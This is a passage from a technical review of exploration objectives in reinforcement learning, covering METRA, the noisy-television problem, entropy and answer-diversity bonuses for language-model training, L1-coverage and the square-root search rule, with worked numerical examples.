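Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, including six exploration methods, one of which was the nearest-neighbour method APT. They used five simulated environments, with eight runs in most comparisons. Two environments gave the agent its body's position and speeds, and three gave it only 64-by-64-pixel images. METRA was the only method that learned to travel in varied directions with the image-based four-legged robot and humanoid. For the walking robots, Park and colleagues counted the squares of floor each method reached at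 any point in training, and METRA reached the most in most environments for the same running time. The exploration methods failed to cover the floor even with the simulated ant, whose state has 29 dimensions. METRA also did best on all five goal-reaching tasks, ahead of LEXA, a method built for reaching goals, although METRA had no extra training for these tasks.

However, the measure of success favours METRA. It counts the squares of floor an agent visits and ignores posture, and METRA concentrates on position. An agent that had tried thousands of leg poses in one spot would score almost nothing. Park and colleagues coloured the floor in the image-based walking environments so that the agent could tell from the pictures where it was. In a simulated kitchen, where the score depended on moving objects such as a kettle, the exploration methods also worked reasonably well. The results are good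 evidence that METRA finds long-distance movement, which many robot tasks need, but weaker evidence for tasks that depend on small, quick changes, such as adjusting a grip.

### The noisy television

Suppose cell 3 of the sixteen-cell corridor contains a television that shows one of 65,536 random images at every step. If the state consists of the cell and the image, cell 3 accounts for 65,536 states and the other cells for 15. An agent that could divide its time freely would maximise state entropy by spending 99.98 percent of its time in cell 3. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. An agent learning a model may also visit noisy transitions on purpose, but maximising state entropy rewards noise whether or not the agent can learn anything from it.

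A screen that is visible from every cell adds the same 11.09 nats to the entropy of every policy, so in principle the best policy stays the same. But the agent must estimate entropy from samples, and most of the difference between two samples now comes from the screen. Guo and colleagues tested GEM in the two-room gridworld with an added square that took one of 65,536 colours at random at every step. With adjacency regularisation, the agent learned as well as it did without the noise. When the regularisation was removed, it did no better than an agent choosing random actions, because the network had organised its states by the colour of the square.

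Adjacency regularisation works here because consecutive colours are unrelated, so a network that kept the colour would place consecutive states far apart and be penalised. METRA's constraint should have a similar effect, because any random image can follow any other. All the images must therefore lie within a distance of 1 of each other, while the ends of the corridor can be 15 apart. Park and colleagues did not include a noise source in their experiments, so this prediction rests only on the argument given here.

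Raw pixels offer no such protection, and neither does a random encoder, which isn't trained to separate noise from the rest of an image. An encoder trained to tell images apart may even emphasise the noise, since it makes every image distinctive. One trained to infer the agent's action from two consecutive images can discard static, because static doesn't help it infer the action, but nothing forces it to. Measures based on time can fail when the noise changes slowly. Drifting clouds, for example, produce images that really are many steps apart, so adjacency regularisation would not filter them out.

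### When the agent sees only part of the state

In the television example, one can also treat the cell as the true state and the image as part of a noisy observation. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations X also covers the hidden states S. They prove that

H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S),

where H(X|S) is the average randomness of the observation once the state is known. High observation entropy therefore guarantees high state entropy only if little of it is noise. For the agent in front of the television, H(X) is 11.091 nats and H(X|S) is 11.088. The bound guarantees only 0.003 nats of state entropy, out of a possible 2.77, and in this case that is the exact value.

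Observations can also hide differences between states. If every state looks the same, every policy has the same observation entropy, and maximising it gives the agent no guidance. In a less extreme case, an agent in the corridor can feel a wall in cells 0 and 15 but cannot tell the other 14 cells apart. It maximises observation entropy by spending a third of its time at each wall and the remaining third in the cells between them. Its state entropy is then at most 1.98 nats.

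Zamboni and colleagues tested both outcomes in gridworlds, with 16 runs per setting. When observations were fairly reliable, an agent that maximised their entropy achieved almost as much state entropy as an ideal agent that saw the true states. When observations were noisier, the gap was large. In a third gridworld, where some observations were almost random and others almost exact, a version that penalised unreliable observations narrowed the gap. This version requires knowledge of how the sensors produce errors. It also leads the agent to spend more time where observations are reliable, which is already a form of targeted coverage.

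### Strings and solutions in language models

The same question arises when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Token entropy, the average randomness of the next token, is therefore action entropy. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Raising token entropy may produce new solutions or only new wordings of an old one.

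Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured the difference by sampling 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics questions. They computed token entropy and also the entropy of the final answers. For two of the models, the two measures moved in opposite directions during training:

| | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% to 65.4% | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
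| DAPO-32B | 43.0% to 61.3% | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |

Part of the fall in answer entropy comes from more correct answers, since a model that always gives the one correct answer has an answer entropy of zero. But the figures also show that token entropy is a poor measure of how varied a model's answers are. In three other models both measures fell, and of two models trained from the same starting point, the one with lower token entropy gave more varied answers.

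Token-entropy bonuses can still help. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), adding one to the training signal substantially improved results, even when the model got many attempts at each question. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) criticises most entropy methods for acting on individual tokens, and adds a measure based on meaning. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a different training method made correct solutions more diverse even though a count of distinct word pairs fell slightly, which suggests that the solutions differed more in structure than in wording.

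Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reward rare final answers, regardless of wording. An answer that the model has given N times earns a bonus of 1/√N. Counting answers is practical because their models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples. The bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it kept sending the model back to wrong answers, even though one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

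They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a negative one afterwards. This version improved test results across models and datasets. Another version penalises repeated answers within the same batch. On unsolved questions, it produced 5.39 distinct answers per batch of eight, compared with 4.81 for GRPO, the standard training algorithm they started from.

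Song and colleagues also prove when merging many strings into one outcome helps. Suppose there are K lines of reasoning but only m final answers. If a lesson from one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer, the reward lost over T attempts grows no faster than √(mT log T), whatever K is. Without that assumption, the model may have to try the lines of reasoning one by one, and the grouping gives no guaranteed advantage. Likewise, treating two of a robot's states as one saves effort only if experience in one is useful in the other.

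Final answers are a crude summary, since two different proofs can end in the same number. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead average the model's internal activity over a response to get a vector h. They score its novelty as

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over earlier responses j.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. If n earlier responses all had the same vector of length 1, a new response with that vector scores 1/(λ + n), while one whose length-1 vector is at right angles to it scores 1/λ. The formula works like a visit count for directions in the model's internal space.

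In one experiment, Tuyls and colleagues generated a large pool of responses to each question and used this score to choose which to check. They also tried raising the temperature, which makes each token more random. Choosing novel responses from an ordinary pool found correct answers more efficiently than choosing at random from the high-temperature pool. But choosing novel responses from the high-temperature pool brought no improvement. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent text scores as novel, much as television static can.

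They also used the score as a bonus during training. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained this way was as likely to find a correct answer in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model was in 256. But the method depends on a good representation, and in the selection experiments the weakest models gained nothing or got worse. Neither Tuyls and colleagues nor Song and colleagues compared their training bonuses with a token-entropy bonus, so their results support exploring over outcomes or representations but don't show how much better it is than rewarding token entropy.

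### A choice of features is a choice of target

A change of coordinates does not alter the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions. Maximising entropy means minimising the divergence from a uniform distribution, so it depends on the coordinates only because they determine which distribution is uniform. Agent B's even coverage of the car's energies is therefore also targeted coverage of the car's speeds, with target density 2x.

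The conversion also works in reverse. A designer who wants an agent to spend half its time in cell 3 of the four-cell corridor and a sixth in each other cell can count cell 3 as three states and ask for uniform coverage of all six. For a continuous quantity, any target density that is positive everywhere becomes uniform if one replaces each value with the share of the target distribution below it.

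Uniform and targeted coverage therefore differ less in their mathematics than in how the designer justifies and states the weights. METRA favours states that take many steps to reach, and Song and colleagues count answers instead of sentences. Like an explicit target, both choices reflect a judgement about which differences matter for later tasks. An experiment comparing uniform and targeted coverage is only informative if both agents use the same description of the state, because otherwise the result may reflect the features rather than the goal.

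## Even visits versus useful data

Suppose the designer has settled how to describe the states, and the agent can visit all of them equally often. Even then, equal visits may not give the best data, because some states take longer to learn about than others. Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a single mobile station that measures pollution at several sites. Readings fluctuate more at some sites than at others. If σ(s) is the standard deviation of the readings at site s, and d(s) is the share of readings the station takes there, the average squared error is proportional to

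Σₛ σ(s)²/d(s).

If the station can divide its time freely, the best shares are proportional to σ. For two sites with σ = 2 and σ = 1, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the sum is 9. Equal shares give 10, so the station would need 11 percent more readings for the same accuracy.

### Noisy transitions need more visits

An agent that knows how its environment responds to every action can plan for any reward, so an accurate model is a sensible goal for exploration without a task. Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, ask how an agent should divide its time to learn one. They count visits to state-action pairs, meaning one action in one state, because each pair has its own probabilities p(s′) of leading to each next state s′. They define the transitional noise of a pair as

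V = (1/√S) Σₛ′ √(p(s′)(1 − p(s′))),

where S is the number of states. V is zero if the outcome is certain, and it is always below 1. In an environment with four states, an action that works 99 times in 100 and otherwise leads to one particular wrong state has a V of about 0.1. An action that leads to one state half of the time and to each of the other three a sixth of the time has a V of about 0.8.

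The agent estimates each probability from how often the transition has occurred. After T visits to a pair, the total error of its estimates is, with high probability, at most a slowly growing factor times

V/√(T + 1) + S/(T + 1).

The second term shrinks faster, so after enough visits only the first matters. A pair that gets a share λ of all steps then has an error proportional to V/√λ. Suppose the agent can divide its steps freely between one pair with V = 0.8 and another with V = 0.1.

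| Share of noisy pair, quiet pair | Average of V/√λ | Larger V/√λ |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.636 | 1.131 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.559 | 0.894 |
| 98.5%, 1.5% | 0.806 | 0.806 |

The average error is lowest when the shares are proportional to V to the power 2/3, here 80 and 20 percent. The larger of the two errors is lowest when the shares are proportional to V², here 64 to 1. Because errors fall with the square root of the number of samples, equal shares need about 1.3 times as many samples to match the average error of the first split, and 1.97 times as many to match the larger error of the second. The 64-to-1 split has a higher average error than equal shares, so an agent can also concentrate its samples too much.

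The worst-case error is a better-justified measure than the average error. If no state-action pair's error exceeds ε, a policy planned from the model loses at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ)² in discounted reward, whatever the reward function is. At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100. A low average error gives less assurance, because the model may still be badly wrong about a pair that matters.

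But Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that the worst-case goal brings back the noisy-television problem if one pair is very noisy and of no interest. With one pair at V = 0.8 and 99 pairs at V = 0.1, minimising the worst-case error sends 39 percent of all visits to the noisy pair, while minimising the average error sends only 4 percent there. Transitional noise measures only how hard a pair is to learn, so the designer still has to decide whether it is worth learning.

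### Weighted entropy

The agent doesn't know V at the start, and it can't visit state-action pairs in arbitrary proportions. Tarbouriech and colleagues first propose an algorithm, FW-MODEST, that minimises the error bound directly. The algorithm uses the Frank-Wolfe technique, as Hazan and colleagues do, and replaces each unknown V with a cautious overestimate. But the calculation becomes unstable when some pairs receive a very small share of the visits, and the proof assumes that every policy eventually visits every state.

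Their second proposal keeps entropy and adds a weight for each pair:

H_w(λ) = −Σ w(s, a) λ(s, a) ln λ(s, a),

with w proportional to V. In practice this means multiplying the reward for visiting a rare pair by the pair's estimated noise. The first estimates of V are almost the same for all pairs, so the agent begins by covering the pairs evenly and shifts towards the noisy ones as it learns which they are. The proof for this method only requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

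Weighted entropy is a heuristic, and no theorem links it to the accuracy of the model. Maximising it can even favour the wrong pair. The function −λ ln λ is largest at λ = 1/e, or 37 percent, so a heavy weight pulls a pair's share towards 37 percent and no further. In the two-pair example, weighted entropy is highest when the noisy pair gets 39 percent of the visits and the quiet pair 61 percent. In the 100-pair example, maximising it gives the noisy pair 23 percent, about six times the share that minimises the average error. This makes the average error slightly higher than with equal shares, but the worst-case error much lower.

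It still did well in the experiments. One test environment is a wheel with one central state and four rim states. Each state has five actions, only one of which has a random outcome. The best policy for weighted entropy divides its steps evenly among the five state-action pairs with random outcomes. The best policy for ordinary entropy over state-action pairs gives them only about a quarter of its steps and spends the rest on actions whose outcome is certain. The other environment is a chain of twelve states in which some actions move the agent to a random state. After two million samples, the average errors were as follows.

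| | Wheel | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 0.00100 | 0.00420 |
| Weighted entropy | 0.00051 | 0.00286 |
| FW-MODEST | 0.00051 | 0.00285 |

The entropy maximiser would need about four times as many samples in the wheel and twice as many in the chain to match the other two. These figures use the ideal shares for each objective, calculated with full knowledge of the environment. Every pair also received at least one sample, which is enough to record an outcome that is certain. Weighted entropy again gave the lowest errors over 20 runs in which the agents had to learn the environment as they went.

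Tarbouriech and colleagues chose both environments for their high and uneven noise. They also generated 30 environments at random, which is a fairer test. Weighted entropy had a lower average error than ordinary entropy in 28 of them, tied in one and did very slightly worse in the other. The gains were modest. Average error fell by about 8 percent in environments with 5 states and 4 percent in those with 20, where noise was also less uneven. Worst-case error fell by 14 and 7 percent respectively. Uneven noise is therefore a good reason to depart from uniform coverage, but the benefit may be small in ordinary environments.

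### Varied states that reveal nothing

When noise is uneven, an entropy maximiser learns more slowly than it could. In the three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues, it learns nothing. The agent begins in a start state and doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. The action TEST leads to state 0 in one world and to state 1 in the other. The action RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. After this first move, the agent stays where it is for ever.

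Let p be the probability of choosing TEST. With discount factor γ, the discounted state distribution gives the start state a share of 1 − γ, and the state entropy is

h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2), where h(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u).

At γ = 0.9 the figures are:

| First action | Shares of start state, state TEST leads to, other state | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.325 |
| Either, by coin toss | 0.1, 0.675, 0.225 | 0.831 |
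| RANDOM | 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.949 |

Entropy falls as TEST becomes more likely, so the agent maximises it only by never choosing TEST. This holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient doesn't help.

Viteri and colleagues judge whether one policy learns more than another by comparing the records they produce. Policy A is at least as informative as policy B if, for any required accuracy, some random procedure can turn A's record into one that looks like B's. The procedure must reach that accuracy in every possible world, without using knowledge of which world is the true one. An agent that has chosen TEST can imitate the record of RANDOM by tossing a coin. The reverse is impossible, because RANDOM produces the same distribution of records in both worlds. Any imitation of TEST's record made from RANDOM's will therefore be wrong at least half of the time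 in one of the worlds.

This criterion doesn't rank every pair of policies. If an agent can read only one of two unknown bits with its first action, and can learn nothing afterwards, the criterion ranks neither choice above the other. In a computer study of 22 small sets of possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues compared pairs of policies chosen by two related objectives. In 21 cases, neither policy's record could be used to simulate the other's exactly. When the criterion doesn't rank two policies, the designer has to decide which information matters more.

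The example also assumes that the agent has one run and no resets. With resets, an algorithm like that of Hazan and colleagues would normally try both actions while looking for the best policy, and trying TEST once would reveal which world the agent is in. The result concerns policies that maximise entropy exactly, so it shows what the objective rewards. What an agent learns while pursuing that objective can differ, because, as Viteri and colleagues note, the training history may contain the missing evidence.

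The entropy here is that of the state distribution averaged over many runs. In any single run the agent leaves the start state and then stays in one place, so measuring each run separately would give 0.325 nats for both actions. The objective also ignores actions. If the agent maximised the entropy of state-action pairs instead, never choosing TEST would no longer be optimal. At γ = 0.9 it would choose TEST in about 17 percent of runs, which is an improvement, but in most runs it would still lack the information TEST provides.

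A reward for information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, solves this example. TEST earns ln 2 = 0.693 nats and RANDOM earns nothing. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible worlds and a prior that gives each a positive probability, undiscounted total information gain is always higher for a strictly more informative policy. But this reward requires a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, which is far more than state entropy requires.

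Other common exploration rewards can fail in the same way as state entropy. In a second environment, the agent chooses at the start between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a random display switched on. Rewards for rare observations and for surprising ones both favour the display, at least over long enough periods.

### Data that serve any later reward

An agent that will later receive a reward function needs data from the states that good policies for that reward might visit. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) therefore measures exploration by the number of reward-free episodes the agent needs before it can plan a near-optimal policy.

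The method of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Learn a set of policies that together visit every "significant" state with reasonable probability.
2. Run these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. For each reward function that arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

A state is significant if some policy can reach it with more than a small probability. The method can safely ignore other states, because a state that no policy reaches in more than one episode in a million can add at most a millionth of the largest possible return to any policy's value. It therefore doesn't try to reach almost inaccessible states, whereas the worst-case criterion would require it to.

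With episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best return for any reward function, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a sixteen-cell corridor with 30-step episodes and ε = 0.1, this is more than a trillion episodes. Like the bound of Hazan and colleagues, it is a poor guide to how long a real run takes.

Maximum state entropy doesn't by itself give such a guarantee. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) points out that Shannon entropy can stay high while the visits to one state-action pair shrink towards zero. A later reward may depend on exactly that pair. The proposed remedy is to maximise Rényi entropy,

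H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ d(s, a)^α,

with α between 0 and 1. Under Shannon entropy, the reward for visiting a pair grows only like −ln d as its share d shrinks. Under Rényi entropy it grows like 1/d^(1−α). If the share falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the first quantity triples, from 4.6 to 13.8, while the second grows about 4,000-fold for α = 0.1.

Both kinds of entropy are highest for the uniform distribution, so maximising them gives different results only when the agent cannot achieve that distribution. For small α, the number of samples needed for successful planning is bounded, and the bound matches that of Jin and colleagues as α approaches zero. Maximising entropy can therefore support a guarantee for any reward, provided the entropy measure gives enough weight to rarely visited state-action pairs.

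### Coverage relative to what is reachable

Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, replace even coverage with a comparison. For each step of an episode, they ask how often the exploring agent visits a place compared with how often any other policy could. The agent follows a mixture m of policies, and its score is

Ψ(m) = max over π of E_π[ d_π(x)/(d_m(x) + ε d_π(x)) ].

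Here x is a state-action pair, d_π(x) and d_m(x) are the probabilities that π and the mixture are at x at that step, and ε is a small constant. E_π averages over the state-action pairs that π visits. Lower scores are better. If the mixture follows π in a tenth of its episodes, π contributes at most 10. The objective is called L1-coverage, and the lowest score any mixture can achieve is the environment's coverability.

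Consider an agent with one choice per episode, and count only the states where it ends up. It can go to state A for certain, go to state B for certain, or gamble. The gamble leads to state R 1 percent of the time and to A the other 99 percent, so no policy can reach R more than 1 percent of the time. Three objectives lead to three different mixtures:

| Objective | Episodes with the gamble | Visits to R |
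|---|---|---|
| Visit the rarest state as often as possible | 99% | 0.99% |
| Maximise state entropy | 51% | 0.51% |
| Minimise L1-coverage, ε = 0 | 25% | 0.25% |

The first objective doesn't account for how hard R is to reach. Amortila and colleagues treat it as a simple form of Jin and colleagues' approach, and the objective only works if every state can be reached with some minimum probability. Jin and colleagues' method would leave R out altogether if its threshold for significance were above 1 percent. L1-coverage needs no threshold, and R counts for little in its average because even the gambling policy rarely reaches R.

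The constant ε limits the penalty for missing a state. With ε = 0, a mixture that never gambles has an infinite score. With ε = 0.1, its score is 1.74, compared with 1.67 for the best mixture, so the agent could ignore R and score only slightly worse.

L1-coverage also treats the noisy television differently from entropy maximisation, which keeps the agent there almost all of the time. No policy can choose which image appears, so L1-coverage counts the television as one destination. If the agent can go to any cell, the best mixture of policies visits every cell equally often. More generally, Amortila and colleagues show that if an environment produces its images from a small number of hidden states, its coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many images there are.

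The L1-coverage objective would also have helped in Viteri and colleagues' environment if the agent had many episodes. It compares state-action pairs, so the best mixture for the first step chooses TEST half of the time.

A low score is useful because it limits how wrong a learner can be where its data are sparse. Suppose a learner's predictions have a mean squared error of q on the data from the mixture. Amortila and colleagues prove that the mean error along the path of any policy is then at most 2√(Ψq), plus a term proportional to ε. If Ψ = 2 and q = 0.0001, the first term is about 0.028. The amount of data needed to learn a good policy for a new reward grows in proportion to Ψ. State entropy has no comparably direct link to later learning, and Amortila and colleagues suspect that entropy is too weak for environments with very large state spaces.

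Amortila and colleagues ran small experiments. In the first, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. They divided its positions and speeds into 132 cells and ran each method ten times. The method based on L1-coverage reached about twice as many cells as the entropy method or random actions, and was the only one to explore both hills. Yet the entropy method had a slightly higher state entropy. This can happen because entropy depends on how evenly the agent spreads its time as well as how many cells it visits. An agent that spreads its time evenly over 50 cells has an entropy of 3.91 nats. One that spends 90 percent of its time evenly across 30 cells and the rest evenly across 70 others visits twice as many cells, but its entropy is 3.81 nats.

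In the second environment, a swinging pendulum, both methods reached every cell and had similar entropy and coverage scores, so the difference seen with the car can disappear when exploration is easy. The car results still show that higher entropy need not mean wider exploration. Neither experiment tested whether the data helped with a later task.

The comparison also doesn't test Shannon entropy directly, because the entropy method used Hazan and colleagues' code, which optimises their alternative divergence objective. On a finite grid, both methods reward a cell roughly in inverse proportion to its past visits. They differ mainly in how they add up and smooth those visits, which may explain part of the car result.

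### When even visits are enough

Uniform coverage is best when all state-action pairs are equally noisy and the agent can divide its visits freely. Giving every pair the same share of visits then minimises both the average and the worst-case model error. Uniform coverage is also best under L1-coverage if the agent can reach any of N states with certainty at a given step, because only an even mixture achieves the best score, N.

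Tarbouriech and Lazaric describe maximum-entropy exploration as related to their own problem in the special case of equal variances. Even then, the two can differ when some states are hard to reach. If measurements in A, B and R are equally noisy in the example with the gamble, minimising the average squared error means gambling in 91 percent of episodes, while maximising entropy means gambling in 51 percent. An agent should put more effort into hard-to-reach states if the goal is to know every state equally well, and less if the goal is to do well on later rewards.

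Even coverage is also a reasonable way to begin. In the error bound of Tarbouriech and colleagues, the term S/(T + 1) doesn't depend on noise, and its average is smallest when all pairs are visited equally often. With four states, it exceeds the noise-dependent term for roughly the first 25 visits to a pair with V = 0.8 and the first 1,600 visits to a pair with V = 0.1. An agent also has little basis for favouring particular pairs until it knows which ones are noisier.

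The choice of error measure also matters. Tarbouriech and colleagues add up the absolute errors in the probabilities. They decided against the Kullback-Leibler divergence partly because it leads to almost uniform sampling. When a pair with k possible next states has been visited T times, and T is large, the expected divergence of the estimates from the true probabilities is about (k − 1)/(2T), however uneven those probabilities are, so a designer who prefers this measure has much less reason to favour noisy pairs.

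If every outcome is certain and the agent knows this, one visit to each pair reveals the whole environment, so the agent has to visit every pair but not equally often. If k of N pairs are equally noisy and the outcomes of the rest are certain, sampling all pairs equally takes about N/k times as many samples as concentrating on the noisy ones. For the wheel, where 5 of the 25 pairs are noisy, that would be about five times as many.

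## How far to concentrate when some states are more promising

Noisy transitions are one reason to visit some states more than others. Another is that the designer may have some idea where the reward is. The agent should then favour the promising states, but in the simplest search problem it should favour them less strongly than one might expect.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a goal is in one of 1,000 cells. With probability 0.9 it is in a known set of 50, and otherwise it is among the other 950. Cells within each group are equally likely, so the probability p that a cell contains the goal is 0.018 for each cell in the set and about 0.0001 for each of the others. At each step the searcher independently draws a cell, choosing cell i with probability dᵢ, and stops when it finds the goal. It may therefore check the same cell many times. An agent that follows one fixed exploration policy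 in every episode until it first succeeds faces a similar problem.

If the goal is in cell i, finding it takes 1/dᵢ draws on average. Averaging over all the places where the goal could be gives

Σᵢ pᵢ/dᵢ.

Under uniform search, every dᵢ is 1/1,000, so the sum is 1,000. If the searcher instead draws each cell in proportion to its probability, dᵢ = pᵢ and every term is 1. The sum is again 1,000, so on average the searcher gains nothing from knowing where the goal is likely to be.

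Increasing cell i's share of the draws, dᵢ, lowers the sum at the rate pᵢ/dᵢ². At the optimum this rate is the same for every cell, because otherwise moving draws from a cell with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would reduce the sum further. The best dᵢ is therefore proportional to √pᵢ, and the sum becomes (Σ√pᵢ)². In the example this is (6.71 + 9.75)², or about 271.

| Share of draws for the 50 cells | Average draws if the goal is there | Average draws if it is elsewhere | Overall average |
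|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (uniform) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 41% (square root) | 123 | 1,604 | 271 |
| 90% (proportional) | 56 | 9,500 | 1,000 |
| 100% (set only) | 50 | never found | infinite |

A cell in the set is 171 times as likely to hold the goal as a cell outside it, but the square-root rule gives it only 13 times as many draws. Proportional search uses too many draws on cells it has already checked. Searching only the set is fastest when the goal is there, but in one case in ten the goal is elsewhere and the search never finds it. The exact split matters little near the optimum, since giving the set anywhere between 27 and 57 percent of draws keeps the average below 300 draws.

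The rule is usually credited to Press (2009), *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, a paper about security screening. If airports screen people in proportion to their estimated probability of being a threat, they keep screening the same innocent people and do no better than with random checks. Cohen and Shenker (2002), in *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, had already derived the same formula for file-sharing networks, where p is how often users request a file and d is the file's share of all stored copies. They also showed that every allocation between uniform and proportional does better than both. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post on the derivation, notes that some language-model developers reached a similar rule by trial and error. They sample words in proportion to each word's frequency raised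 to a power, and a power of about one half tends to work best.

Lee and colleagues derive the rule for reinforcement learning by choosing the target shares that minimise the average of their upper limit on the number of episodes needed to find a goal. When the agent only has to get within some radius of the goal, they first smooth the goal probabilities over that radius, and the formula is then only approximate. For example, if two possible goals are so close together that one state counts as reaching both, the agent should go to that state, but the formula would spread its visits around both goals.

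### A searcher with a memory

A searcher who can cross off the cells already checked should begin with the 50 likely ones and then move on to the rest. This takes

0.9 × 25.5 + 0.1 × (50 + 475.5) = 75.5

looks on average, compared with 500.5 in random order. Searching the likely cells first is now safe, because the searcher leaves them once they are exhausted. The square-root rule therefore applies to searchers who cannot keep such a list, for instance because there are too many states to record.

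In this example, searching without a memory takes 3.6 times as long as searching with one. Press calculates the same ratio for other probability distributions. It is about 2 if the goal is equally likely to be in any of a limited number of cells. If the probability follows a bell curve in ten dimensions, the ratio is about 8, which is small given how many cells such a space contains.

A searcher may also look in the right place and miss the goal. A robot could reach the right drawer, for example, and fail to open it. If a look at the right cell succeeds with probability sᵢ, the best shares for a searcher without memory are proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so cells where the goal is easy to miss need more draws. A searcher with a memory should always look next where success is most likely, given the failures so far. With s = 0.5 everywhere, this means looking eight times at each of the 50 likely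 cells before trying any cell outside those 50. Even a searcher with a memory must now repeat looks, and Press finds that the square-root rule comes closer to the best strategy as the goal gets easier to miss.

### Matching a chosen state distribution

An agent cannot draw states at will, so it needs a policy whose visits have the desired shares. State marginal matching, the method of Lee and colleagues, replaces the uniform target with any distribution p* that the designer chooses. The agent minimises D(d‖p*), which is the same as maximising

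H(d) + Σₛ d(s) ln p*(s).

In practice, the reward for each state s is ln p*(s) − ln d(s). Suppose the target p* in the four-cell corridor is one half for cell 3 and one sixth for each other cell, and the agent's current shares d are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are then −1.44, 0.51, 0.51 and 1.61, so the agent moves away from cell 0 and mostly towards cell 3. Without the entropy term, −ln d(s), it would go to cell 3 and stay there.

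A designer can also start from an ordinary reward function r and make p* proportional to e^r. A state whose reward is 2 higher than another's then has about 7.4 times its probability under p*. Lee and colleagues used this conversion to give competing methods the same information as their own.

In one test of state marginal matching, an agent starts where several long corridors meet, and the target distribution puts equal weight on the far end of each. State marginal matching consistently explored about 60 percent of the corridors to the end, while soft actor-critic rarely explored more than 20 percent. Another test used a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve. Policies were trained in simulation and then run on the real hand, where those trained by state marginal matching turned the valve further in both directions than those trained by the other methods. When the real hand learned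 without a simulator, over about nine hours, it again explored a wider range of angles with state marginal matching than with soft actor-critic.

These experiments show that the method explores well, but neither compares a concentrated target with a uniform one. Only one small test checked whether the agent follows a lopsided target, which gave more weight to states with a block on the left half of a table. Over four runs, state marginal matching ended about half as far from the target as soft actor-critic did. A simple bonus based on visit counts did equally well, and no method matched the target exactly. The test didn't measure whether the lopsided target helped the agent find goals sooner.

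An imperfect match to the target can matter a great deal, because D(d‖p*) heavily penalises visits to states with a tiny target share but barely penalises missing them. Suppose the target in the 1,000-cell problem is proportional to the goal's probability. An agent that searches only the 50 likely cells is 0.11 nats from this target, although it misses the goal in one case in ten. An agent that searches uniformly always finds the goal eventually, but it is 1.99 nats away. A square-root target increases the penalty for searching only the likely cells to 0.90 nats.

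### Once the agent has found some reward

When a task's reward is available, the agent can estimate for itself which states are promising by their value, which is the reward it expects to collect from there onwards. Many methods add a bonus for state entropy to the task's reward, but *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) found that the two can work against each other. As the task's reward leads the agent to visit high-value states more often, the entropy bonus becomes larger in low-value states and leads the agent back to them. The problem is worst when the high-value states form a small part of the environment.

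Their remedy is to maximise H(S|V), the average entropy among states of similar value V. If each state has one definite value, then

H(S) = H(V) + H(S|V).

Dropping H(V) removes the incentive to spread time evenly across different values. Suppose an agent spends 90 percent of its time evenly over 50 high-value cells and the rest evenly over 950 low-value ones. An ordinary entropy bonus of −ln d(s) is 4.0 in a high-value cell and 9.2 in a low-value one. If the bonus is computed only among cells of the same value, these become 3.9 and 6.9. The gap shrinks from 5.1 to 2.9 and no longer grows as the agent spends more time in the high-value cells. The remaining gap is there because the low-value group is larger, so the preference for high-value cells still has to come from the task's reward.

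Kim and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour estimate in which the distance between two states is the larger of their difference in position and their difference in value. Suppose a new state has one neighbour that is 0.1 away in position and differs in value by 2, and another that is 1 away in position and differs in value by 0.1. By position alone, the nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, so the bonus is small. With value included, the distances are 2 and 1, so the nearest neighbour is 1 away and the bonus is larger. An agent that has just passed through a narrow gap can therefore receive a large bonus even though it has visited the cells on the near side many times.

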